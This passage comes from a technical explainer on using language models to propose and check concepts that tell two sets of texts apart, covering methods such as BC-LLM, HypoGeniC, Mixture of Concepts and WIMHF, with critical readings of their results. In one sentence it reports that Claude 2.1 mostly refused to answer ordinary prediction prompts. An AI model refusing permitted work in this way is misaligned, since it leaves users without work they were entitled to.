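| 370 concepts suggested in advance | 55.5% | not tested |

A concept bottleneck model with 312 human-annotated features reached 65.8%, and ResNet50, an image classifier that isn't restricted to named concepts, reached 66.4%. BC-LLM reached 68.0%, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since its interval runs from 61.4% to 74.7%. All the methods were tested on the same 37 tasks, so comparing them task by task would have been more informative.

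The experiment also gives some evidence that BC-LLM's concepts become less vague with more training data. With a third of the training images, BC-LLM's concepts for buntings included uninformative ones such as "sharp beaks", which all buntings have. With the full training set, the concepts moved towards features that distinguish the species.

The second experiment tested whether BC-LLM could recover known concepts. Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and simulated an outcome that depended on five facts about the patient: alcohol use, smoking, recreational drug use, unemployment and retirement. They trained models with six concepts on 100 to 800 notes. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that used the true concepts, and it recovered more of them than the other methods did.

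However, they defined recovery generously, counting a learned concept as correct if its labels had a correlation above 0.5, in either direction, with those of a true concept. The researchers checked that the matching pairs were closely related, but one concept in a pair could still be broader than the other. The measure of precision also doesn't penalise repetition. With six places and five true concepts, a model can score 100% only if at least two of its concepts match the same true one.

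BC-LLM returned many versions of the smoking concept. Feng and colleagues consider this desirable, because the data weren't enough to tell the versions apart. That makes sense when the versions appear in different sampled lists, since the variation shows uncertainty about the wording. A developer who wants one list still has to merge them.

In the third experiment, BC-LLM added four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. The models were trained on 1,000 patients and tested on 500 others. BC-LLM raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64, while the method that proposes concepts only once and the one that only adds concepts both reached 0.59. The interval for BC-LLM was 0.58 to 0.70, so these differences could be due to chance.

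Four clinicians rated how relevant each concept was to readmission, without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5 out of 3, while no other method's averaged more than 2.1. Some, such as whether the patient's follow-up appointments had been scheduled, were specific enough to suggest an intervention. But "complex medical history" appeared in 59% of the sampled lists, despite the rule against questions without clear answers. A vague concept can evidently avoid being replaced if it predicts well enough.

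### Which step helped

Feng and colleagues did not test BC-LLM with individual steps removed, so the results don't show whether dropping concepts explains its performance. The closest comparison is the method that only adds concepts, but it differs in two ways, because it can't revise earlier concepts and its proposer gets a few badly predicted examples instead of a summary of all the data.

The summary alone could solve part of the problem in the opening example. Among the responses that engage the user, 15 of the 16 that end with a question are from A, compared with 27 of the 53 that don't. A regression on all the responses would detect this difference even with "engages the user" still on the list. The misclassified examples don't show it because they leave out the 15 responses from A that the vague concept already classifies correctly.

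The bird results suggest that both looking at the data and iterating help. With GPT-4o-mini, proposing once from key phrases was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than using the 370 concepts suggested in advance, and BC-LLM's further rounds added 4 points. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the further rounds added 8.2 points. The method that only adds concepts did much worse than proposing once when the proposer was GPT-4o-mini, but better when it was Haiku, so the case against only adding concepts seems to depend on the proposer. A more direct test would compare two versions that get the same summary and number of candidates, where only one can drop concepts.

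*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) adds a little more evidence for the acceptance step. In its system, a language model repeatedly rewrites several hypotheses after seeing their errors. The system accepts a rewrite with probability min(1, L(new) / L(old)), and an ablation supports this filter. The formula occasionally lets a worse hypothesis replace a strong one, although the paper states that a strong hypothesis never gets worse. L is also computed on the same small batch of examples that prompted the rewrite, so a hypothesis that fits only that batch could pass. BC-LLM's separate testing half guards against this.

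### What the guarantee assumes about the proposer

Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and rounds, BC-LLM will spend almost all its time on the set of K concepts that predicts the label most accurately. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate or inconsistent. The most accurate set need not be the most specific one.

The proof makes two strong assumptions. First, for any K − 1 concepts already in the model, the best addition must be a missing member of the best set. Second, the proposer must suggest that concept with a probability of at least some fixed η, however large the dataset gets. If the proposer would never suggest "ends with a question to the user", the theorem doesn't guarantee that more rounds will find it.

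The first of these conditions rules out a case where vague concepts are especially likely to persist. Suppose smoking, drinking and drug use all raise the risk of some illness, and all three are missing from the model. The best single addition might be "substance use", because it captures part of each effect. The program could then keep choosing this broad concept, since it replaces only one concept at a time and no single specific concept predicts as well. Feng and colleagues' simulation was easier in this respect because smoking lowered the probability of the outcome while alcohol and drugs raised it, so a concept combining them would have mixed opposite effects.

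Paraphrases also conflict with the theorem's assumption that the best set of concepts predicts better than every other set by a fixed margin. If two wordings of a concept always get the same labels, sets that differ only in which wording they use will tie. This is a minor problem in practice, since a user could treat the wordings as one concept, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover this case.

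The theorem also guarantees little about the five loops used in the experiments. In the proof, the chance of reaching the best set within one loop is at least η^K. With η = 0.1 and five concepts, that is 1 in 100,000. Real runs probably get there much faster than this lower bound suggests, and BC-LLM starts with a loop in which it takes the best candidate each time. But the evidence that it succeeds after five loops comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

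### HypoGeniC's scored bank of hypotheses

HypoGeniC, from *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also replaces old hypotheses, but it scores each one separately. It starts with a bank of hypotheses that a language model proposes from a few labelled examples, then goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example, the language model makes a prediction with each of the k highest-scoring hypotheses. If enough of these predictions are wrong, the example goes into a pool. When the pool is full, the language model proposes new hypotheses from it, and HypoGeniC keeps the highest-scoring of the old and new hypotheses.

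The score, or reward, is:

reward = share of correct predictions + α × √(log t / n)

Here t is the number of training examples so far, n is how many of them the program has tested this hypothesis on, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for hypotheses with few tests. With α = 0.5 and t = 100, a hypothesis that is right on 70 of 100 examples gets a reward of 0.81, and one that is right on 6 of 10 gets 0.94. The program would therefore test the newer hypothesis further before discarding it.

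This score does not favour hypotheses that differ from one another. If "longer reviews are truthful" scores well, "more detailed reviews are truthful" probably will too, and both can stay in the bank. BC-LLM would keep the second only if it improved predictions when the first was already in the model.

Zhou and colleagues tested HypoGeniC on a synthetic task about shoe sales and three real ones: identifying fake hotel reviews, and predicting which of two headlines or tweets would be more popular. Each task had 200 training and 300 test examples. They also measured accuracy without any updates, using the best of the initial hypotheses. On the real tasks, updating raised accuracy by an average of 5.8, 8.1 and 7 percentage points. The table compares those figures with results from the published version in which HypoGeniC also had to rely on a single hypothesis:

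| Task | Model | No updates | Updates, one hypothesis | Updates, best reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Claude 2.1 | 70.3% | 67.3% | 75.3% |
| | Mixtral | 60.3% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 56.0% | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Headlines | Claude 2.1 | 57.3% | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| | Mixtral | 59.7% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 44.0% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| Tweets | Claude 2.1 | 59.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
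| | Mixtral | 60.7% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 45.0% | 56.3% | 61.0% |

Most of the average gain on headlines and tweets comes from GPT-3.5, whose initial hypotheses did worse than guessing. For the other two models, the updates made almost no difference on average when HypoGeniC used one hypothesis. The best reported figures come from trying several settings and ways of combining hypotheses, so they may overstate the benefit of the updates. The columns may also differ in other settings, and each figure has a standard error of almost 3 points. These results are consistent with the later test by Liu, Yu and He, in which HypoGeniC did no better than a single prompt.

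HypoGeniC beat ordinary prompts with three examples by an average of 24.9 points on tweets, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that one model's results inflate this average. Claude 2.1 scored 0.3% with those prompts because it mostly refused to answer. Without Claude, the average advantage is 6.5 points.

On reviews from other cities and websites, the accuracy of HypoGeniC's hypotheses rose by an average of 3.3 points, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa's fell by 11. This is stronger evidence that the hypotheses didn't just describe chance patterns in the training reviews. Some were also fairly specific. One, for example, was that truthful reviews are more likely to mention special occasions like birthdays or weddings.

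Zhou and colleagues found that at least one hypothesis in the bank gave the right answer on 84% to 89% of examples in the real tasks, which they take as a sign of quality. The result also suggests that the hypotheses may be redundant. If three hypotheses were each right 60% of the time and made independent errors, at least one would be right on 94% of the examples. The banks held 3 or 20 hypotheses, so many hypotheses must have failed on the same examples. These hypotheses may have been versions of one idea, or the examples may have been hard.

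### Later versions

Several papers have since built on HypoGeniC. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combine hypotheses from data with hypotheses from published research. They report that human accuracy improved by 7.44% and 14.19% on two tasks. These gains show that people could apply the hypotheses, but not that the hypotheses were new, since a familiar hypothesis can help people as much as a new one.

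*HypoEval* (2025) adapts the method to scoring the quality of texts. An example goes into the pool when enough hypotheses predict a score too far from the correct one. The system removes redundant hypotheses only at the end, before it assembles the final bank, so duplicates can still take up places during the search. Each source can fill at most half of the final bank.

ExperiGen, the system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), made a larger change by pairing a model that proposes hypotheses with one that tests them by writing code. Using Qwen3-32B, it had the highest accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, with a relative improvement of 6% to 17% over HypoGeniC and a method based on sparse autoencoders. It could also test hypotheses about how a comment ranks within its discussion thread, which a verifier can't check by reading the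 comment alone, so the improvement may come from better tests as well as better proposals.

All these methods need labelled examples. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) criticises HypoGeniC for relying on benchmark questions with known answers. The criticism is fair for scientific discovery, but it matters less when comparing two sets of texts, because the set each text came from is always known.

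### Residual vectors and deleted concepts in image models

Image researchers have tried other ways of finding missing concepts and removing repeated ones. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that first predicts labels from a list of named concepts. It then adds several unnamed vectors and adjusts them to improve the predictions that the named concepts get wrong. Finally, it turns the vectors into named concepts one at a time by pulling each towards the closest words in a large candidate list. This method finds what is missing before anyone has to describe it, but it can't produce concepts outside that list.

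The system from Jiang and colleagues both adds and deletes concepts. It records which image categories each concept supports. If two concepts support exactly the same categories with similar strength, it deletes the one that contributes less. Later prompts list the deleted concepts so that the language model doesn't suggest them again. The system also requests new concepts for any category that the remaining ones can't identify.

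Like merging by correlated labels, this can remove a distinct concept. If a red crest and a black mask both support only "cardinal", the system could delete one. Jiang and colleagues report a 6% increase in accuracy across six datasets, but they also changed how the model scores concepts, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much the deletions contributed.

### The cost of labelling every candidate

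BC-LLM needs about n × K × T calls to the verifier, where n is the number of texts, K the number of concepts and T the number of loops. The readmission model, with 1,000 patients, four concepts and five loops, needs 20,000 calls. The verifier answers ten questions per call, or about 200,000 in total. Proposing four concepts once would take 1,000 calls and 4,000 answers. The additional labelling raised AUC from 0.59 to 0.64, though this increase is uncertain, and led to better ratings from four clinicians.

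Feng and colleagues argue that BC-LLM is much more efficient than labelling hundreds or thousands of concepts in advance. However, they compare the number of BC-LLM's calls, each of which covers ten candidates, with the number of concepts in the other methods. In the bird experiment, BC-LLM made up to 25 replacements with ten candidates each, or as many as 250 questions per image, compared with 370 for the list suggested in advance. BC-LLM does reduce the number of questions, but by much less than the comparison implies unless the list suggested in advance is very long.

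A developer with 1,000 responses who wants ten concepts would have to label up to 500 candidates on every response over five loops. VibeCheck scores at most 30 candidates in its three rounds. A modified BC-LLM could reduce this work by labelling 100 responses first and dropping candidates that are clearly worse than the old concept before labelling the rest. This would no longer give exact probabilities for the sampled lists, but a developer who only wants a good list may not need them.

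## Sampling many hypotheses: temperature and Mixture of Concepts

The simplest way to get more concepts from a proposer is to run it again, as the 2022 system did to collect its 60 hypotheses. A further run adds more if the answers vary, so developers often try to increase variation by raising the temperature.

### How temperature changes the next word

A language model writes an answer one word (or word fragment) at a time. It gives every possible next word i a score zᵢ, and the temperature T controls how these scores turn into probabilities:

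probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the proposer has written "Model A's responses are more" and only three words can follow: "detailed" with a score of 3, "thorough" with 2, and "playful" with 0.

| Temperature | "detailed" | "thorough" | "playful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

As T approaches 0, the proposer always writes "detailed". Raising T from 1 to 2 makes "playful" about 3.5 times as likely, which is what the developer wants. But almost half of the probability that "detailed" loses goes to "thorough", which expresses the same concept.

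A higher temperature also makes unsuitable words more likely, and a vocabulary contains many of them. Suppose one word fits the sentence and 100,000 others don't, each with a score 30 points lower. At a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing one of the 100,000 is about one in 100 million. At 2 it is about 3%, so a 50-word answer would have a 78% chance of containing at least one unsuitable word. Top-p sampling limits this by drawing only from the most probable words, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to total at least p. With p = 0.95, it would exclude all 100,000 unsuitable words, because the fitting word alone has a probability of 97%.

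Training on human preferences may be one reason why proposers vary so little to begin with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find a response more helpful if its wording was more typical, meaning that a base model (one without preference training) gave it a higher probability. The researchers therefore model the reward as true quality plus α times the log-probability under the base model, and they estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. If a developer trains a model to maximise this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, then among equally good answers

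trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

This has the same form as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. If β equaled α, γ would be 2, and the effect would be like moving from the second row of the table to the first. Setting the temperature to 2 wouldn't simply undo this, because it would also flatten the differences between good and bad words.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that also traced the loss of variety to preference training rather than to the sampling settings. After such training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. But TruthfulQA consists of factual questions, and a user may want a single meaning for many of them.

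### How many distinct concepts repeated draws find

Suppose the proposer suggests concept i with probability pᵢ in each of n independent draws. The chance that the concept never comes up is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so

expected number of distinct concepts = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

For example, one concept might have a probability of 0.5, five others 0.08 each, and another ten 0.01 each. The first might be "more detailed", and one of the last ten might be "ends with a question to the user".

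| Concepts | Expected to appear in 20 draws | Expected to appear in 60 draws |
|---|---|---|
| One with probability 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five with probability 0.08 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Ten with probability 0.01 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Total | 6.9 | 10.5 |

The additional 40 draws add only 3.6 concepts, mostly rare ones, and about 20 of those draws return the most common concept again. The expected number of concepts found would reach 15 of the 16 only after about 230 draws. A proposer that never repeated itself would find all 16 in 16 draws, so preventing repeats can help much more than drawing more often. Neither approach can find a concept whose probability is zero.

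### Temperature in rule-induction problems

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, tested temperature on problems where a program can count distinct hypotheses. Each problem gives a few example inputs and outputs, and the model has to find the rule that connects them. For instance, the inputs might be lists of numbers and the outputs their lengths. The model states its hypothesis in words and then writes it as a Python function. The program treats two hypotheses as the same if their functions give the same outputs for the same inputs. If a function fits all the examples, the system submits it and tests it on new inputs.

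At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini often repeated itself. On list problems that it failed to solve, 8 hypotheses contained an average of 2.92 distinct ones, and 32 contained 7.89. (Elsewhere the paper gives 4.26 distinct hypotheses out of 8 for the same model and benchmark, apparently across all the problems. This is odd, since repeats of the correct rule should make that average lower, and the researchers don't explain it.)

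Lee and colleagues then tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2 on the list problems and small-grid puzzles. The number of distinct hypotheses rose until about 1.33 and then levelled off, while accuracy improved only up to about 1.0. At 1.67 and 2, a substantial share of the responses were so degenerate that they contained no usable function. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 eliminated these responses, but Lee and colleagues suspect that it also caused the levelling off. If so, developers who use it to keep the text readable lose some variety.

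Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.33 made the hypotheses more varied but did not solve more problems. Some of the added variety may have come from programming errors, since a function with a bug gives different outputs and so counts as a new hypothesis. Similarly, in text comparison, a concept could differ from the others only because it describes the texts incorrectly.

### Listing hints before generating hypotheses

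Lee and colleagues' alternative, Mixture of Concepts (MoC), makes the model vary its approach before it writes any hypothesis. What they call a concept is a hint, such as "arithmetic operations", rather than a property of a text. The method has three steps:

1. **List.** In one call, the model reads the examples and lists K simple ideas that might help to find the rule.
2. **Generate.** In K separate calls, the model reads the examples again with one of the hints, then writes a hypothesis and a function.
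3. **Select.** The system submits a function that fits all the examples.

The model has the earlier concepts in its context when it writes the next one, and Lee and colleagues found that it rarely repeats itself within a list of concepts. If the hidden rule is to return the length of a list, the concept "arithmetic operations" leads to a wrong hypothesis, but "counting or length-based operations" leads to the right one.

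They compared MoC with ordinary repeated sampling on four benchmarks: transformations of number lists (List Functions), 5 × 5 grid puzzles (MiniARC), basic Python tasks (MBPP+) and text edits (Playgol-str). The table gives averages over all four, with eight hypotheses per problem and a temperature of 1.

| Model | Distinct hypotheses, ordinary sampling | Distinct hypotheses, MoC | Accuracy, ordinary sampling | Accuracy, MoC |
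|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.21 | 4.58 | 39.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 4.71 | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.58 | 5.58 | 39.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.81 | 4.53 | 43.7% | 47.8% |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But variety increased only modestly, with eight different hints leading to only about five distinct hypotheses.

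The comparison uses the same number of hypotheses for both methods, but MoC takes slightly more compute because it needs one additional call for the list and each hint makes a prompt slightly longer. This matters little, because GPT-4o-mini did about as well with 8 MoC hypotheses (43.7%) as with 16 ordinary ones (42.7%). For the other three models, 8 MoC hypotheses also roughly matched 16 ordinary ones.

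Hints might also help by improving the model's reasoning, without adding variety. To check this, Lee and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and generated a single hypothesis. With a hint, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen and fell by 1.2 for GPT-4o, so variety probably accounts for most of the gain in these models. The evidence for variety is weaker for GPT-4o-mini, which gained 4.0 points from a hint with one hypothesis, almost as much as the 4.5 points it gained with eight.

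Using more hints isn't always better. With a total of 32 hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini solved 47.8% of problems using 32 hints with one hypothesis each, 52.0% using 16 hints with two hypotheses each, and 45.4% using ordinary sampling. A second attempt can correct a programming error, and some hints suggest more than one rule.

MoC also did at least as well as a method that revises hypotheses based on which examples they get wrong. With GPT-4o, revision, with two rounds of four hypotheses, solved 52% of the list problems, compared with 53% for MoC and 47% for ordinary sampling. With GPT-4o-mini, revision solved 39%, compared with 49% for MoC and 43% for ordinary sampling. Like the HypoGeniC results, this suggests that showing a model its errors doesn't reliably lead to better hypotheses.

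A good hint can help a model find a rule that ordinary sampling misses. In one problem, the rule was to return "False" for prime numbers and "True" for everything else. None of more than 500 ordinary samples from GPT-4o-mini gave this rule, but MoC found it within 64 hypotheses, one of which had the hint "prime numbers". Lee and colleagues picked this problem and one other as illustrations, so the two don't show how often MoC succeeds where ordinary sampling fails.

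### What would change with real text

All four benchmarks are rule-induction tasks, where each problem has a hidden rule and running a proposed function shows whether it fits the examples. But when a developer compares two models' responses, many concepts can be true at once, and there is no exact test for any of them. Lee and colleagues' results are a reason to try MoC on model outputs, but they aren't evidence that it works there.

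Mixture of Concepts could be adapted to text. In the first call, the proposer would read some response pairs and list areas in which the models might differ, such as endings, formatting, examples and attitude towards the user. In each later call, it would look for one specific difference in one of those areas. It should be more likely to suggest "ends with a question to the user" if the prompt directs it to endings.

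But a proposer that has to find a difference in how responses end may report one even if there is none. In rule induction, the system can reject a wrong function with very little computation, whereas a verifier has to label many responses to reject a wrong concept. The hints could also be as generic as the list of differences that GPT-4o wrote from memory in the VibeCheck study. The hints "depth", "completeness" and "informativeness" might then all produce the concept "more detailed".

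The baseline would also have to be stronger than a proposer that returns one concept at a time. VibeCheck already gets five to ten concepts from each call, so it has some of the benefit of a list. MoC should have to beat VibeCheck when both give the verifier the same number of candidates to check.

### New examples for each run

A system described as having "many proposers" may vary the temperature, the examples, the prompt, the number of answers per call or the model. Of these, only new examples give the proposer more information about the two sets of texts.

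The formula for distinct concepts assumes independent draws, and draws aren't independent if every run reads the same examples. In the running comparison of models A and B, about 16% of samples of five pairs contain at least three A responses that end with a question. Suppose the proposer suggests the concept half the time when it reads such a sample and never otherwise. A single run has about an 8% chance of suggesting it. If 20 runs all read the same sample, the chance that at least one suggests the concept is still only about 16%, because every run misses it if that sample has fewer than three such responses. If each run reads a new sample, the chance is about 80%.

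Raising the temperature can't make up for this, since a proposer can only guess at a behaviour that is missing from its examples. Lee and colleagues always used the same examples for a given problem, which makes sense when only a few exist. So their experiment doesn't show how much new examples would add on real text.

### Rewording the prompt or assigning a viewpoint

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested several rewordings of a creative prompt. They had 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI write metaphors about 12 topics, such as time and friendship, with 50 responses per model, topic and wording. In one wording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else.

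The rewordings greatly increased variety as measured from numerical representations of the text. With the poet persona, the effective number of dimensions over which the pooled responses varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. A language model also labelled the idea behind each response. By those labels, the effective number of ideas (a count that gives rare ideas less weight) rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not a significant change.

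The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. However, the share of responses it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, so the count may have missed some new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't measure whether the metaphors were any good.

Telling one proposer to act as a linguist and another to act as a psychologist could cause the same problem. The two might describe the same difference in different words, which a developer could detect from the correlation between the verifier's labels. A viewpoint is more likely to help if it directs the proposer to different properties of the text, as the hints in MoC do.

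### Several answers in one call

Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, has the model write several answers at once and give a probability for each. A typical prompt asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The prompt can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The researchers argue that when a model is asked for a distribution, its most typical reply is a varied set rather than the one stereotyped joke it would typically give to "tell me a joke".

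In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over prompts for a single answer, with the same total number of answers. Zhang and colleagues report that it also consistently beat the other methods they tested. But the increase combines the effects of listing several answers and stating probabilities, and the diversity score is based on numerical representations, so it can also rise when answers differ only in wording. They mention hypothesis generation as a possible use but didn't test it.

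*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that ask for one answer, two answers or as many answers as possible. It tested 18 open models on 1,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, with 50 answers per question. Its score, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 18.5% with one answer per call, 19.7% with two and 23.8% with a full list. For a randomly chosen model, the score rose from 9.9% to 18.1%.

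Average answer quality was lower in the lists than with one answer per call, and it kept falling towards the end of the list. With a concept proposer, the verifier would therefore have to reject more candidates.

The metaphor experiment contains further evidence for lists, although Schaeffer and colleagues don't present it that way. Of the 750 responses about time, 132 offered several metaphors. All the responses together contained 37 different comparisons, and 26 of them appeared only in those 132. Five of the 15 models wrote most of the multiple-metaphor answers, so part of the difference may come from which models wrote them.

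Separate lists can still overlap heavily, as the runs in Yang and Shi's experiment did. So a developer who wants 60 hypotheses would probably do better with several short lists, each based on new examples, than with 60 single answers or one list of 60.

### Using several models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, even though they could have different blind spots. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper describes two main clusters in the results, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

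Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the two clusters but not the concentration. They labelled 2,150 responses from 43 models in the original study and found that 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. In their own 15 models, the river's share was 80.5%. Both sets also contained many rare comparisons, so the distribution resembles the earlier example with 16 concepts, only more lopsided. Adding models evidently didn't remove the dominant answer. (People might also choose the river most of the time, since it is a very old metaphor, and neither study has a usable set of human responses for comparison.)

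Much of the variety in the 43-model set came from one model that answered with brainstormed lists. Without its 50 responses, the number of different comparisons falls from 144 to 78, even though the other 42 models wrote 2,100 responses. Changing the answer format can therefore add more variety than changing the model.

Liu and colleagues tested mixing more directly by taking 25 answers from each of two models instead of 50 from one. On questions from real conversations, the two best models together scored 25.6%, compared with 23.8% for the best one alone. On a smaller, curated set of questions, mixing lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%. When they used one part of the conversation questions to choose the models and another to test them, one model and two models both scored 23.8%.

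Choosing the model separately for each question worked better. Always using the model that turned out to be best for that question raised the score to 33.0%, and a router trained to predict the best model in advance reached 26.3%. A developer comparing two sets of texts has only one question, so the practical equivalent is to try several proposers on a small sample and keep the one that yields the largest number of distinct concepts that pass verification.

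The developer should count only verified concepts, because a weak proposer can look creative if nobody checks its suggestions. For example, the strongest model overall had just one billion parameters and produced 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was lower than that of a randomly chosen model's answers.

### Reasoning models and 6,749 scientists

The largest study of model-generated hypotheses so far suggests that the type of model matters. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. They had 26 models propose hypotheses: 19 ordinary chat models, five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two systems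 that carry out extended research. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who rated hypotheses based on their own papers.

Non-reasoning models produced hypotheses for the same paper that were more similar to one another. Reasoning models differed more from each other and covered a wider range of ideas. This finding is based on numerical representations of the hypotheses, not the scientists' ratings. It should be read with caution because, in the metaphor experiment, the same kind of measure rose sharply while the number of identifiable ideas barely changed.

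The study also doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause. Four of the five reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the non-reasoning group included several small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Bao and colleagues state that size alone doesn't explain the difference, but they didn't run the same model with reasoning turned on and off. Similarity *between* models also doesn't show how often one model would repeat itself over 60 runs. A developer could reasonably try a reasoning model as the proposer, but should measure the repetition rather than assume it will go away.

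The scientists' ratings are more useful for judging claims of novelty. Three language models that rated the same hypotheses agreed only weakly with the scientists, with correlations of at most 0.35 on any dimension. Existing automatic measures were little better than chance at picking the more novel of two hypotheses. This casts doubt on the novelty scores in HypoBench and similar studies, where a language model was the only judge.

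All 26 models also proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no difference, less often than the human authors did, and access to web search didn't fix this. Sampling from more models adds little when they all give a kind of hypothesis a very low probability. Explicitly asking for that kind in the prompt would be a more direct remedy, but Bao and colleagues measured only what the models proposed spontaneously.

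## Holding response length constant: What's In My Human Feedback

Sixty sampled hypotheses are of little use if twenty of them say in different words that the preferred answers are longer. VibeCheck's results showed that telling a proposer to avoid known concepts doesn't reliably prevent this. But a program can count words exactly, so a developer can correct for length statistically and estimate how well a concept predicts preference among responses of equal length.

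### Subtracting what length predicts

Residualizing means subtracting from a variable the part that a known confounder predicts. To residualize the concept "detailed", an analyst fits a regression that predicts how detailed a response is from its length. The residual is the actual value minus this prediction, so it is positive when a response is more detailed than usual for its length. The analyst then checks whether the residual predicts preference.

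Another way is to put the concept and its confounder into one linear regression:

preference = b₀ + b₁ × concept + b₂ × length + error

Both methods give the same b₁. To see why, suppose that all variables have a mean of 0, and write the concept as r × length + residual, where r is the slope from the analyst's first regression. Substituting this into the equation gives

preference = b₀ + b₁ × residual + (b₂ + b₁ × r) × length + error

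The residual is uncorrelated with length, because the first regression removed that correlation. It is also uncorrelated with the error, because least squares leaves an error that is uncorrelated with both the concept and length. Dropping length from the equation therefore doesn't change the coefficient of the residual, which is b₁. (In a logistic regression, the analyst has to keep length in the model alongside the residual to get the same coefficient.)

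The partial correlation measures the same relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, after removing length from both the concept and the preference. If C is the concept, P the preference and L the length, then

partial correlation = (r_CP − r_CL × r_LP) / √[(1 − r_CL²) × (1 − r_LP²)]

Suppose that length has a correlation of 0.40 with preference. The other numbers in this example are also invented.

| Concept | Correlation with preference | Correlation with length | Part explained by length | Partial correlation |
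|---|---|---|---|---|
| "detailed" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.03 |
| "ends with a question to the user" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 | 0.14 |

Without the control, "detailed" looks twice as important as the question. With it, almost nothing remains of "detailed", and the question comes first.

The result for "detailed" is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it isn't very stable. If the concept's correlation with length were 0.60, the partial correlation would be 0.08; at 0.80, it would be −0.04, and raters would seem to dislike detail slightly. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.03, so the analyst couldn't distinguish either 0.03 or −0.04 from zero.

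This kind of control also removes only a linear relationship. Suppose raters choose the longer response in 70% of pairs, however much longer it is, and care about nothing else. If the differences in word count are normally distributed, the concept "is the longer response" still has a partial correlation of about 0.25 with preference after the analyst controls for the difference in words. It would rank above the closing question, even though it measures only length.

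### From response pairs to 32 features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF for short), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies such a control to human preference data. It finds recurring differences numerically before a language model describes any of them:

1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The program subtracts response B's numbers from response A's.
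2. **Compress.** A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which an average of four are active for any pair.
3. **Describe.** GPT-5 reads pairs on which a feature is strongly active and puts the feature into words.
4. **Check.** GPT-5 mini applies the description to other pairs, and the program drops features whose descriptions don't match their activations.
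5. **Regress.** A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to preference when the difference in word count is held constant.

The autoencoder learns from every pair, but it can miss a rare difference that contributes too little to the embeddings to be represented by one of the 32 features.

Standard sparse autoencoders allow only positive activations. When the researchers tried one, it learned redundant pairs of features, one for a concept's presence in response A and another for its presence in response B. They therefore allowed negative activations so that one feature could cover both cases, which removes a source of duplicates before a language model describes the features. They also trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the differences both from its first eight features alone and from all 32, which encourages a mix of broad and narrow features.

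### Choosing among five descriptions

For each feature, the program takes five pairs from the 5% with the highest activations, and GPT-5 describes what most clearly distinguishes the two responses. The prompt requires a concrete attribute and gives "is helpful" as an example that isn't concrete enough. The program repeats this with different samples until it has five candidate descriptions.

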